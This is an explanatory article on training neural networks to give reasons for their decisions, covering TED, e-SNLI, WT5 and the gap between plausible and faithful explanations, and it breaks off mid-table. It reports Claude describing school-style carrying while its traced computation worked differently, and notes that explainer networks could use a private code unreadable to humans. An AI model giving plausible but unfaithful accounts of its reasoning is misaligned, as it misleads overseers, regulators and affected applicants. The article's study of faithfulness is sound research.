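# Training Neural Networks to Explain Their Decisions, and How Far to Trust the Explanations

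## Explanations, decisions and the difference between plausible and faithful

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The output, generally called the network's decision, can be a class such as "approve" or "reject", an answer to a question, or an action. Parameters have no readable meaning, so looking at them would not tell a bank customer why a network turned down a loan application.

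Some methods train a network to output a reason together with its decision, or train a second network to write the reason. An explanation is an output offered as the reason for a decision, and it can be a code from a fixed list, a highlighted passage of the input or free text. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader, and faithful if it describes what led the network to its decision. Explanations from these methods are often plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

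### Five places for a reason

Supervised training uses examples that each pair an input x with a target y. For a loan, x might hold the applicant's income, debts and years in the job, and y the decision of an experienced loan officer. The network computes a probability p(y | x) for each possible decision, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between output and target into a single number. A common choice is −log p(y | x), which is zero when the network gives the officer's decision a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Over many examples, an algorithm repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss depends on the network's outputs and not on how it computes them, any internal procedure that produces the right outputs achieves a low loss.

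To train a network to give explanations as well, someone has to supply a third item, the reference explanation e. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), a proposal from IBM Research, compares this to training a new loan officer. The supervisor goes through old applications, shows the correct action for each and gives the reason, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". Suppose the supervisor rejected one application, from a person with a low income and a small car loan, for insufficient salary. There are five ways to build a network that gives that reason.

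The simplest method puts the reason into the label. For example, the target changes from "reject" to "reject, insufficient salary". Each pair of a decision and a reason code on a fixed list is a separate class, and the network predicts one of them as in ordinary classification.

A network can also decide first and explain afterwards. For example, it outputs "reject" and then generates the explanation "the salary is too low for the amount requested" word by word, with probability p(e | x, y). A single network that learns both outputs is called a joint model. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a thesis on networks that explain their answers about images, Ambsdorf (2022) points out that because the decision already exists when the writing begins, nothing in the structure ties the explanation to whatever produced the decision.

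In the reverse order, the model generates the explanation first, p(e | x), and then the decision, p(y | x, e) (notation from Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). The sentence about salary comes first, and "reject" follows from the application and the sentence together. A stricter version, the pipeline, uses two separately trained networks, the second of which must decide from the explanation alone. Today's language models use the looser version when they write reasoning text (also called chain of thought) before an answer, so they can still draw on the original input in ways the text does not mention. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning text as convincing because it resembles a logical derivation, but liable to omit factors that affected the answer.

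If the bank cannot or will not retrain the network that makes its decisions, called the target network, it can train an explainer network. The explainer receives the application and the decision, and writes a reason for the decision. It has no access to the target network's internal computation.

An explainer network can instead read the target network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing the application. In the loan case, the explainer might report that the target network has represented the applicant's income as low. Reading activations gives the explainer access to the computation itself, but its report may still be inaccurate.

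### The two properties

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language processing, gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Some authors write "persuasiveness" for plausibility, and "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for something close to faithfulness.

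Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness. Ambsdorf quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that a sound argument for the correct answer exists independently of any network, and that a network may reach the same answer by another route. An explanation can therefore be persuasive because it is true of the world, yet misdescribe how the network reached its answer.

The AI company Anthropic traced the internal activity of one of its Claude language models as it added 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one path in the network computed a rough value for the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1. This explanation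 is plausible because every step is correct arithmetic, but it is unfaithful because it does not match the computation the researchers traced. Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the evidence that the parallel paths exist is stronger than the evidence that no carrying took place anywhere.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, as an example from US credit law shows. Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. The official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, discusses a scoring system that marks an applicant down for "age of automobile". The lender must disclose that reason even if the applicant cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. The letter may look like a mistake to the applicant even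 though it is accurate.

It is also incomplete. The same commentary lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it affected the decision, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Any explanation short enough to read approximates a much larger computation, so it leaves out information and for some inputs will not match that computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Under that strict standard, a single mismatch is enough to disprove a method, and by 2020 researchers were producing one disproof after another, which Jacovi and Goldberg called unproductive.

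Jacovi and Goldberg proposed judging faithfulness on a "grayscale" instead of giving a blanket verdict. A method might be faithful enough for one network and task, such as classifying film reviews, but not for another, such as answering questions. It might also be faithful enough for only some inputs. A bank, for example, could find that its explanations are faithful for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed. A grayscale is more useful, but someone must decide how much faithfulness is enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal criteria for the field to develop. In 2026, Sun still described faithfulness as an open validation problem, because a network's decision process is not directly observable and the available tests rely on different assumptions and can disagree.

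### What the training target leaves out

The central difficulty is visible in the loss. For a joint model that decides and then explains, training typically lowers a sum of the form

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(e | x, y)

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the explanation gets. Both targets, y and e, come from the loan officer. The reference explanation records why the officer rejected the application, or why a person in that position would. No term in the sum refers to why the network did.

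Suppose two networks both reject the application and write that the salary is too low. One rejects it because of the low salary, and the other because of the applicant's postcode, since poor neighbourhoods and rejections went together in the bank's records. In the second network, a separate part reads the salary and writes the explanation. If the two networks give the same output probabilities on every training example, their losses are equal, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which pattern is easier to learn. Only the network that relies on salary gives a faithful explanation, and the training data cannot be used to tell which one that is, because the officer wrote the reason before either network existed.

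*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes faithfulness as a relation between a specific model's reasoning and its output, not a property a dataset can have. A factor that influences one network's decision may be irrelevant to another's. Researchers also cannot write the correct explanations once and reuse them throughout training, because the network and the true reasons for its decisions change as training proceeds.

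Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot write training targets that give the network's reasons rather than their own, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This is a strong argument against human-written targets, but it does not rule out targets based on measurement. A researcher can change one part of the input, observe whether the decision changes, and build a training target from the result. Such a target is still a substitute for the network's actual reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls its own targets "pseudo-ground truth" and aims only to make the network's explanations more faithful than they were, not fully faithful.

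The gap matters most when the network is wrong. If it rejects an applicant whom the officer approved, the dataset contains the officer's reason for approving the applicant but no reason for rejecting them. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that we should be able to interpret incorrect decisions just as well as correct ones. But a network trained on officers' reasons has no examples of reasons for its own errors, and may well produce the kind of explanation that usually accompanies a rejection.

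Language models have the same problem even when nobody has assembled a dataset of explanations for them. They learn from human writing and are then trained further on the preferences of human raters. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that both stages favour text that seems coherent to people, so models produce plausible explanations by default. Anthropic offers a similar guess about how Claude explains adding 36 and 59. Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such examples to copy.

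Explainers that read activations can partly avoid depending on human-written reasons. In a natural language autoencoder, one network turns the target network's activations into text and another rebuilds the activations from that text, so the accuracy of the reconstruction can serve as the training signal. But a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is either plausible or faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a text reporting that a model is deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The two networks could also settle on a private code in which each word stands for some direction in the activations. Reconstruction would then succeed even though a human reader would learn nothing from the text.

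### Who needs a faithful explanation

Hind and colleagues write that their method seeks to replicate the reasoning of a human expert rather than probe the model's own reasoning. Whether that is good enough depends on who wants the explanation. They distinguish four groups: people who use a network's recommendation to make a decision, people affected by the decision, regulators, and the builders of the system. In their view, methods that examine the inside of the network suit builders, while explanations taught by example serve the other three groups better because an expert has already phrased them in terms those readers understand.

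Builders need faithful explanations because they want to know whether the system works as intended. If a network rejects an application because of the postcode but its explanation gives salary as the reason, the explanation hides the fault they are looking for.

The claim about affected people is harder to accept. Hind and colleagues themselves say that a loan applicant wants to know whether they were treated fairly and what would have to change for a different result. A clear explanation helps with this only if it is also accurate. An applicant who is told that their salary was too low, when the cause was their postcode, may find a better-paid job, apply again and be rejected again, and never learn that they might have grounds for complaint.

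Lawmakers and courts have tended to ask for both. The CFPB commentary requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an understandable description of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Colorado's approach is somewhat different. From January 1, 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's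 amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). That is valuable, but a list of everything the network used does not show which item decided the outcome.

Regulators want to verify that decisions are safe and fair. Hind and colleagues suggest that evidence about the overall process, including the training data, may satisfy them. If it does, they depend less on explanations of single decisions. But if a regulator uses these explanations to look for discrimination, plausible ones that omit the postcode would defeat the purpose.

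People who act on a network's recommendation, such as loan officers, doctors and judges, want grounds for confidence in it, and a plausible explanation makes them confident whether or not the recommendation deserves it. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from the day of the week of the appointment but explains its prediction by white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The doctor sees familiar medical factors and accepts the prediction. A faithful explanation would have looked absurd and alerted the doctor to the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue similarly that for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

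Some readers do not need a faithful explanation. Agarwal and colleagues note that a student who asks a language model for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and would gain little from learning that the network had memorised the answer. Similarly, a reason copied from an experienced colleague is the right one to give a trainee loan officer who wants to learn the bank's lending policy.

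## Adding a reason to each training label

TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) adds a reason code to each training label, much like the codes that accompany credit scores. Codella, Hind and colleagues first described the method in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018), and Hind and colleagues detailed its simplest version a year later.

### How TED fuses decision and reason

TED starts with triples (x, y, e) of input, decision and reference explanation, and assigns a number to each distinct explanation. A short program then combines y and e into a single label, and any ordinary classification algorithm can train on the inputs and combined labels. When the trained classifier outputs a combined label for a new case, another short program splits it back into a decision and an explanation. The classification algorithm doesn't change, so a bank could keep the one it already uses.

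Hind and colleagues illustrate this with eight cancer patients and three treatments, A, B and C. An ordinary training set would record only who received which treatment. TED adds one of five reasons to each record:

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Fused label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

The classifier now chooses among five classes instead of three. If it outputs A2 for a ninth patient, the doctor sees treatment A with reason 2. It cannot output B1 because no training example has that label, so any reason it gives is one that an expert paired with that treatment.

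Splitting a treatment's probability across several fused labels can make the classifier choose a less probable treatment. Suppose it gives A1 and A2 a probability of 0.3 each and B3 0.4. The doctor sees treatment B because B3 has the highest probability, although the probabilities for treatment A add up to 0.6. Adding up the probabilities of the fused labels for each treatment before choosing one would avoid this.

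The reasons can take any form and need not mention the input fields. An officer could write "loan information is not trustworthy", which no single field records. But if one officer writes "insufficient salary" and another writes "salary too low", TED treats the two phrases as separate classes and splits the examples between them. Hind and colleagues suggest a more structured vocabulary to prevent this.

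### The first two experiments

In 2019 no ready-made datasets included experts' reasons, so Hind and colleagues wrote rules to produce reasons. Their first dataset contained all 4,520 legal unfinished positions in tic-tac-toe. Four rules, applied in order, chose a move for each position and gave the reason: win, block the opponent, create a threat, or else take an empty square. Pairing each of the nine squares with each of the four reasons gives 36 fused classes.

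A small neural network with one hidden layer was trained on 90% of the positions and tested on the rest. It chose the preferred move 96.5% of the time when trained on moves alone and 97.4% of the time when trained on the fused labels. With the fused labels, it also gave the correct reason 96.3% of the time. The gain in move accuracy is only about four positions out of some 450, so it is better evidence that the extra classes did no harm than that they helped.

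The second experiment used about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with a record of whether each borrower later fell at least 90 days behind on payments. These records also came without reasons, so the researchers took two rules for identifying good borrowers from an earlier project, which had learned them from the data. Both rules check the number of credit agreements in good standing, an outside risk score and card debt as a share of the credit limit, but with different thresholds.

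The two rules matched the real repayment records only 72% of the time. TED requires every reason to agree with its label, so the researchers changed the label wherever the rules contradicted it, which implies they changed about 28% of the labels. They then assigned each application one of eight reasons. Two were for good borrowers and identified which rule the applicant satisfied. The other six were for bad borrowers and identified which conditions the applicant failed.

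A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the altered labels with 99.2% accuracy when trained without reasons and 99.6% when trained with them. It gave the correct reason 99.4% of the time. Hind and colleagues concede that these figures may be artificially high. After the relabelling, the decision and the reason both followed exactly from three columns of the table, so the forest only had to recover two short rules. The experiment therefore shows that TED can learn reasons that follow simple logic, but it shows little about the reasons a loan officer would give and even less about why real borrowers fell behind.

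### Shared layers and nearest neighbours

A network can also predict the decision and the reason as separate labels. In the multi-task version of TED, both tasks share the early layers, then one set of later layers outputs the decision and another outputs the reason. Training lowers the same kind of weighted sum as for the joint models above. This avoids a long list of fused classes. Without fused classes, however, the network can output a decision and a reason that contradict each other, such as "approve" with "too much existing debt".

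A further version looks up similar cases. The network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates. For a new input, the method finds the training examples with the nearest coordinates and takes a weighted average of their decisions and reasons, with closer examples counting for more. Extra training can improve the coordinates. Let f_a and f_b be the coordinates of two examples, and cos(f_a, f_b) their cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the loss for a pair was

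- 1 − cos(f_a, f_b) if the two examples had the same reason, which pulls them together
- max(cos(f_a, f_b) − m, 0) if they had different diagnoses, which pushes them apart until their similarity falls to m.

*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports the results of this test, which used three possible diagnoses, one of them melanoma, and 47 "reasons". Each reason was a group of lesions that a non-expert had put together because they looked similar, so giving a reason meant saying which group a lesion resembled. Without reasons, a network got 70.5% of the diagnoses right, which is modest given that about two thirds of all the images showed benign moles. Nearest neighbours with the extra training raised this to 73.3%, but gave the right reason only 34% of the time. The best score for reasons, about 45%, came from a different network, a multi-task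 one that got just 65% of the diagnoses right. All these scores were well below the near-perfect ones on the rule-made datasets.

The lookup has one advantage over the fused classifier. Its diagnosis is an average over the neighbours, so a doctor who sees them can see what the last step of the computation used. But the neighbours do not show why the network placed the new image near them.

In the same study, the researchers tried to predict how pleasant 476 molecules smell, using 19 other ratings, such as sour, musky and burnt, as the reasons. When they sorted pleasantness into three bands, the best lookup method put 65% of the test molecules in the right band, compared with 52% for the better of two baselines without reasons. However, the test set had only 69 molecules, and on the original 100-point scale a baseline without reasons had the smallest error of any method. The ratings are also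 doubtful as reasons, because people who rated a smell as burnt were describing it and weren't asked why they found it unpleasant.

### Missing, inconsistent and real reasons

Real experts skip cases and contradict each other. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, simulated both problems with the fused-label version of TED. They used the credit data again and a dataset of 9,999 employees, some of whom were at risk of leaving their company. Rules again produced all the decisions and reasons. One of the researchers, a manager with 17 years' experience, wrote most of the employee rules, with reasons such as "promotion lag" and "disappointing evaluation".

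To handle missing reasons, the researchers trained a model on the examples that had them, to predict the reason from the input and the decision. They used its predictions to fill in the missing reasons, then trained TED on the completed dataset. When only 10% of the examples came with reasons, accuracy fell slightly for three of the four classification algorithms they tried, and even at 1% it fell only moderately. The fourth, a support vector machine, was unstable throughout.

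To simulate disagreement, they let the threshold for "high debt" vary from case to case, as it might between loan officers. In other runs, they occasionally shifted a value to the next category, as if someone had misread it. Accuracy fell gradually. The two tree-based algorithms stayed close in accuracy to an "oracle" that already knew the original rules, which suggests that most of their errors came from the noise.

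With more than 30 reasons in the credit data, a random forest still scored close to 100% on both decisions and reasons, but the accuracy of LightGBM, another tree-based algorithm, became erratic. In some settings, LightGBM's decisions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than when it predicted decisions alone. So a bank that adds reason codes should check that its decisions have not become less accurate.

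The result for missing reasons is encouraging, but it depends on how the reasons were produced. Hind, Wei and Zhang suggest that the reasons took few examples to learn because they were logical. When a loan officer's reasons depend on judgement, a filled-in reason is only a guess at what the officer would have said.

Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, tested a related network, JOEL, against reasons from real analysts. JOEL predicts whether a payment is fraudulent and which of twelve concepts apply to it, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history". Its decision layer takes the concept layer's outputs as input. The researchers labelled 9.3 million payments from an online retailer by mapping the rules of an existing fraud-detection system to these concepts. Three fraud analysts then labelled another 1,561 payments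 by hand.

The researchers scored the concepts by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random payment with the concept above a random payment without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over the twelve concepts was 0.84 against the rule-made labels but only 0.54 against the analysts' labels. Further training on 1,000 of the payments the analysts had labeled raised the average to 0.61 on the remaining 561. The score for "suspicious items" rose from 0.29 to 0.71, but "nothing suspicious" fell from 0.42 to 0.34, perhaps because the analysts understood the concepts differently. A high score on rule-made labels is therefore weak evidence that a network will give the reasons an expert would.

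*Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), also on e-commerce fraud, combines the two kinds of label. The network trains either on the many rule-made labels first and then on the few trusted ones, or on a mixture of both from the start.

### What collecting reasons costs

Among the TED researchers, Codella and colleagues write that experts often need no more time to give a label and a reason than to give the label alone, and Hind, Wei and Zhang call the extra work negligible. But one of the studies they cite for this, *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), found that giving reasons took much longer. Four people classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their choice. Three of them took roughly twice as long as when they only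 classified the reviews, and the fourth took more than four times as long. Zaidan and colleagues considered this close to a worst case, because people marked five to eleven passages on average to support a single yes-or-no label.

Later evidence is more favourable. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and asked some of them to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds when they copied sentences and 27 when they didn't. The times converged only after some practice, and only 8% of the workers had done the 20 tasks that counted as experience, although they supplied about half of all the judgments.

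Asking for reasons also improved the labels. A single worker's judgment agreed with the official one 80% of the time when the task required supporting sentences, and 65% when it did not. Having to point to evidence may make workers read more carefully, or discourage those who would otherwise guess.

Both studies timed people who marked or copied text. Picking a code from a list could be faster, but explaining a medical or loan decision may take more thought than explaining the label on a film review. Adding reasons to old datasets is harder still, because the person who made the decisions may have left or forgotten why. Some labels also never had a reason behind them. For example, if the label records that a borrower defaulted, the officer who approved the loan cannot tell why from the application alone.

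### The case for copied reasons

Hind and colleagues accept these drawbacks because reasons in an expert's own terms suit the people who will read them. Experts can supply such reasons even when people can't interpret the input, such as the thousands of chemical measurements that describe each molecule in the odour data.

A fixed list also lets an auditor read every reason the system could give for denying a loan, and object to any that are unlawful or absurd, before the bank starts using it. Writing the reasons may also expose bias in the old decisions, because an officer will find it harder to justify a prejudiced rejection. Applications with the same reason should resemble each other, so any that differ from the rest are worth rechecking.

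These are real advantages, but they concern the experts' decisions and the wording of the output. Hind and colleagues claim no more than that, since they aim to replicate an expert's reasoning. They also say that TED's explanations will be accurate if the training explanations are accurate and representative. "Accurate" here means that the system gives the reason an expert would have given, which is not necessarily the system's own reason.

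### A correct reason that played no part in the decision

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 old loan applications, 500 from people with high debt and 500 from people with low debt. Its loan officer rejected everyone with high debt, giving the reason "too much existing debt", and approved everyone else, giving the reason "low debt". The town has a northern and a southern postcode. Of the applicants with high debt, 475 live in the north, and of those with low debt, 475 live in the south. Postcode therefore matches debt level in 950 of the 1,000 applications.

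Suppose the bank trains a network with TED, and the network learns to use only the postcode. It outputs "reject, too much existing debt" for every northerner and "approve, low debt" for every southerner. The table compares it with a network that uses only the debt field.

| Out of 1,000 applications | Reads only postcode | Reads only debt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 950 | 1,000 |
| Correct reasons | 950 | 1,000 |
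| Outputs that change if only the debt field changes | 0 | 1,000 |
| Outputs that change if only the postcode changes | 1,000 | 0 |

The postcode network gives the right decision and the right reason 95% of the time, but debt has no influence on its output. All its explanations are unfaithful, including the 950 that match the officer's. The 5% of errors would probably not reveal this. Real officers are less consistent than the one in this example, so a network that did read the debt field would also miss some labels, and 95% would look like a very good score.

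Codella and colleagues might reply that this explanation does what an explanation should, which is help people verify the output. When the network rejects a northerner with high debt, a clerk can open the file, find the debt and confirm that the rejection follows the bank's policy. The clerk could also catch the 25 northerners with low debt whom the network rejects, because their files contradict the stated reason. The explanation is therefore useful for checking single decisions, but in the other 475 rejections the check succeeds and the clerk learns nothing about the postcode. If new housing later mixes the two neighbourhoods, so that postcode matches debt in only 600 of 1,000 applications, both scores fall to 60%, and the earlier explanations would not have warned the bank.

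The auditor's list does not help either. Neither of its two entries mentions the postcode, because the list shows what the network can output, not what it can use. Scoring the network's reasons against the officer's can also penalise a faithful explanation. If the network rejects someone because of debt and gives debt as its reason, but the officer had written "insufficient job stability", the network's reason is scored as an error.

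Accuracy on reference explanations is more informative when the possible causes would lead to different decisions on the test cases. That is true of only 50 of the 1,000 applications, and the postcode network gets every decision and every reason wrong on those 50. The tic-tac-toe test was stronger because it drew positions at random from all legal unfinished ones, which left fewer regularities for a shortcut to depend on. Even there, a high score only rules out shortcuts that would have failed on the test positions.

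Image classifiers show the same problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) studies networks that first predict concepts such as "red fruit" and then decide from those concepts alone. A network might predict "red fruit" by detecting a fruit bowl. The prediction could then be "spurious yet accurate", and the concept would not explain the decision, even though the decision depends on it.

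Their tests resemble the last two rows of the table. One test holds fixed the part of the input that defines a concept, changes everything else, and records the largest change in the predicted concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The postcode network would score 1, the worst possible result, for "high debt", because changing the postcode alone reverses its output. Raman and colleagues found that many of the concept-based models used in practice respond to irrelevant parts of the input, sometimes even when the training data contain no shortcut to learn.

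## Training one network to write an explanation after its answer

TED can give only the reasons on its list. A network that writes its explanation word by word can produce sentences that appear nowhere in the training data, which helps when nearly every case needs its own reason, as in natural language inference. In this task, the network reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither.

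*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is "contradiction", and the reference explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A code from a fixed list, such as "incompatible descriptions", might cover this pair but would leave out the stick and the hands.

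### The joint loss

A joint model learns how probable a label y and an explanation e are together, given the input x. That probability is a product of two others:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the joint loss from the first section with λ set to 1:

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

The label term, −log p(y | x), is the ordinary classification loss. The explanation term, −log p(e | x, y), is small when the network, given the input and the correct label, finds the reference explanation probable. Because the explanation is a series of words e₁, e₂, and so on, its term is a sum over those words:

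−log p(e | x, y) = −Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

Suppose that partway through training, the network gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.7 for the pair about the stick. The label term is then −ln 0.7, about 0.36. Next, the network receives the correct label, even if it gave another label a higher probability, and has to predict "Holds". It then receives "Holds" and has to predict "a", and so on through all eleven words. If it gives each correct word a probability of 0.5, each adds 0.69 to the loss, and the explanation term is about 7.6. The total loss for this pair is about 8.0.

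Given a new pair with no reference explanation, the network picks the most probable label. It then chooses the words of the explanation one at a time, basing each on the input, the label and the words so far, until it outputs an end marker. It therefore explains the label it picked, even when that label is wrong.

In the example, about 95% of the loss comes from the explanation because the explanation is longer. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, count an average of 2 tokens (words or pieces of words) per label in e-SNLI and about 17 per explanation. To compensate, they multiply the label's part of the loss by 0.8 and the explanation's by 0.2. This balances the two tasks but doesn't add a term to the loss that links the explanation to the label.

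### Half a million written explanations

e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, an existing dataset of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered most, and then wrote an explanation. The website rejected copies of either sentence and anything shorter than three words. Workers also had to reuse at least half of the words they had highlighted and add some they had not, because a good explanation should say how the key words are connected.

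Some workers still submitted empty formulas, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", with both sentences copied in full. The researchers listed these templates, searched the dataset for close matches and collected new explanations for the 11% they found. They estimated the final error rate at 9.6%. It was about twice as high for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise, so there is little to explain.

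The workers explained why a label they had been given was correct, so their explanations don't even record how a person made the decision, whereas a loan officer's reasons might.

The answer-first network that Camburu and colleagues built has three parts. The first turns the two sentences into lists of numbers, the second is a classifier that computes the label from those lists, and the third writes the explanation from the same lists and the label. The third part receives only the label from the classifier, not the computation that produced it.

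Adding explanations barely reduced the network's accuracy. Over five training runs, it labelled an average of 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. The explanations were poor. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete arguments. The network had labelled 80 of these pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 counted as correct. The researchers had chosen the network's settings for label accuracy alone, and networks trained only to write explanations wrote better ones.

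An automatic score would not have shown this. The network's explanations scored 22.40 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts. Explanations by people scored 22.51 when compared with other people's explanations of the same pairs. The network scored about as well as people did, so Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task.

In one test pair, three young men in hoods stand in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they pose for a picture. The network answered "neutral" instead of "entailment" and explained that being in the middle of a street does not mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues say the network chose "neutral" because it overlooked the camera. They may be right, but the explanation can't establish this. The network wrote it after choosing the label, and any good defence of "neutral" would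 leave out the camera, whether or not the network had missed it when choosing.

### WT5

Two years later, in *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues at Google (2020) trained a model to produce both labels and explanations without a separate part for each. They started from T5, a language model already trained on a large collection of web pages. T5 handles every task by turning one text into another, so they gave it a sentence pair as text and trained it to output a label, such as "contradiction". To get an explanation as well, they put the word "explain" in front of the input and extended the target output to, for example, "contradiction explanation:" followed by the reference explanation.

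T5 can learn to write a label and then an explanation without any change to its loss. It already learns by predicting each word of its target from the words before it, so putting both in the target trains it on them jointly. Training can also include examples without explanations, whose inputs leave out the word "explain".

The largest version of WT5, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly. For each of 100 examples, five raters read the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label. A majority approved 90% of WT5's explanations but only 78% of those that people had written for the dataset.

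On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, WT5 also beat the human-written explanations, by 30% to 16%, but the human-written explanations were poor. For example, one question asks what you fill with ink to print, and CoS-E gives the answer "printer" with the explanation "health complications". On film reviews and reading comprehension, where an explanation is a set of highlighted passages, WT5 scored slightly lower than people.

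WT5 needed few example explanations in training. With all the labels but only 100 explanations, it still beat the previous best BLEU score on e-SNLI. Narang and colleagues also trained it on e-SNLI's explanations together with the labels of MNLI, a dataset with more varied text, and raters approved 82% of the explanations it wrote for MNLI. The 2018 network scored below 2% on MNLI, but it had not been trained on MNLI's labels and its explanations were graded differently.

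The raters judged whether an explanation supported a label but could not see how WT5 had arrived at that label, so their approval is evidence only that the explanations were plausible. Narang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their method a surface-level improvement and warning that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of describing what caused its prediction.

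### Two skills in one set of weights

In one of WT5's test pairs, the premise describes a person about to roll a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is "A person is napping on the couch". WT5 answered "contradiction" and explained that a person can't do both at the same time. This is a good reason, but the label can often be guessed from the hypothesis alone. In SNLI, words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise, and a network that sees only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right. WT5 could have chosen "contradiction" because of the word "napping", and only afterwards compared the two sentences to write its explanation.

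The joint loss would be just as low in that case, as with the two networks that rejected a loan for different reasons. At each training step, the algorithm adds two corrections to the parameters, one that makes the correct label more probable and one that makes the reference explanation more probable. If the same internal comparison helps produce both, both corrections may strengthen it. But a large network can instead learn a shortcut that produces labels and a separate mechanism that produces explanations. When WT5 writes its explanation, it can draw on activations from when it chose the label, so it could explain its choice faithfully, but the loss does not reward it for doing so.

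Camburu and colleagues found some evidence that shortcuts are less of a problem for explanations than for labels. They trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were right, but the explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. This suggests that writing a correct explanation usually requires both sentences. But a joint model has both sentences when it writes, so a correct explanation shows that it can compare them, but not whether it did so to choose the label.

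Current models can also make decisions without being able to explain them. In *TLRD* (2026), a study of predictions from tables of data, language models fine-tuned on labels alone kept competitive accuracy in some cases but almost completely lost the ability to explain their predictions. Many ignored the request for an explanation or produced malformed text.

Still, training on explanations can change the decisions. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to label user prompts as safe or unsafe and add a one-sentence reason. The model gave its verdict first, so writing the reason could not influence that verdict. Training with reasons nevertheless raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 78.7% to 82.7%, averaged over safe and unsafe prompts.

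This could mean that the model had learned to decide for the reasons it gave. To find out where the gain came from, Alderete and colleagues retrained the model with the wrong reasons:

| What followed the verdict in training | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
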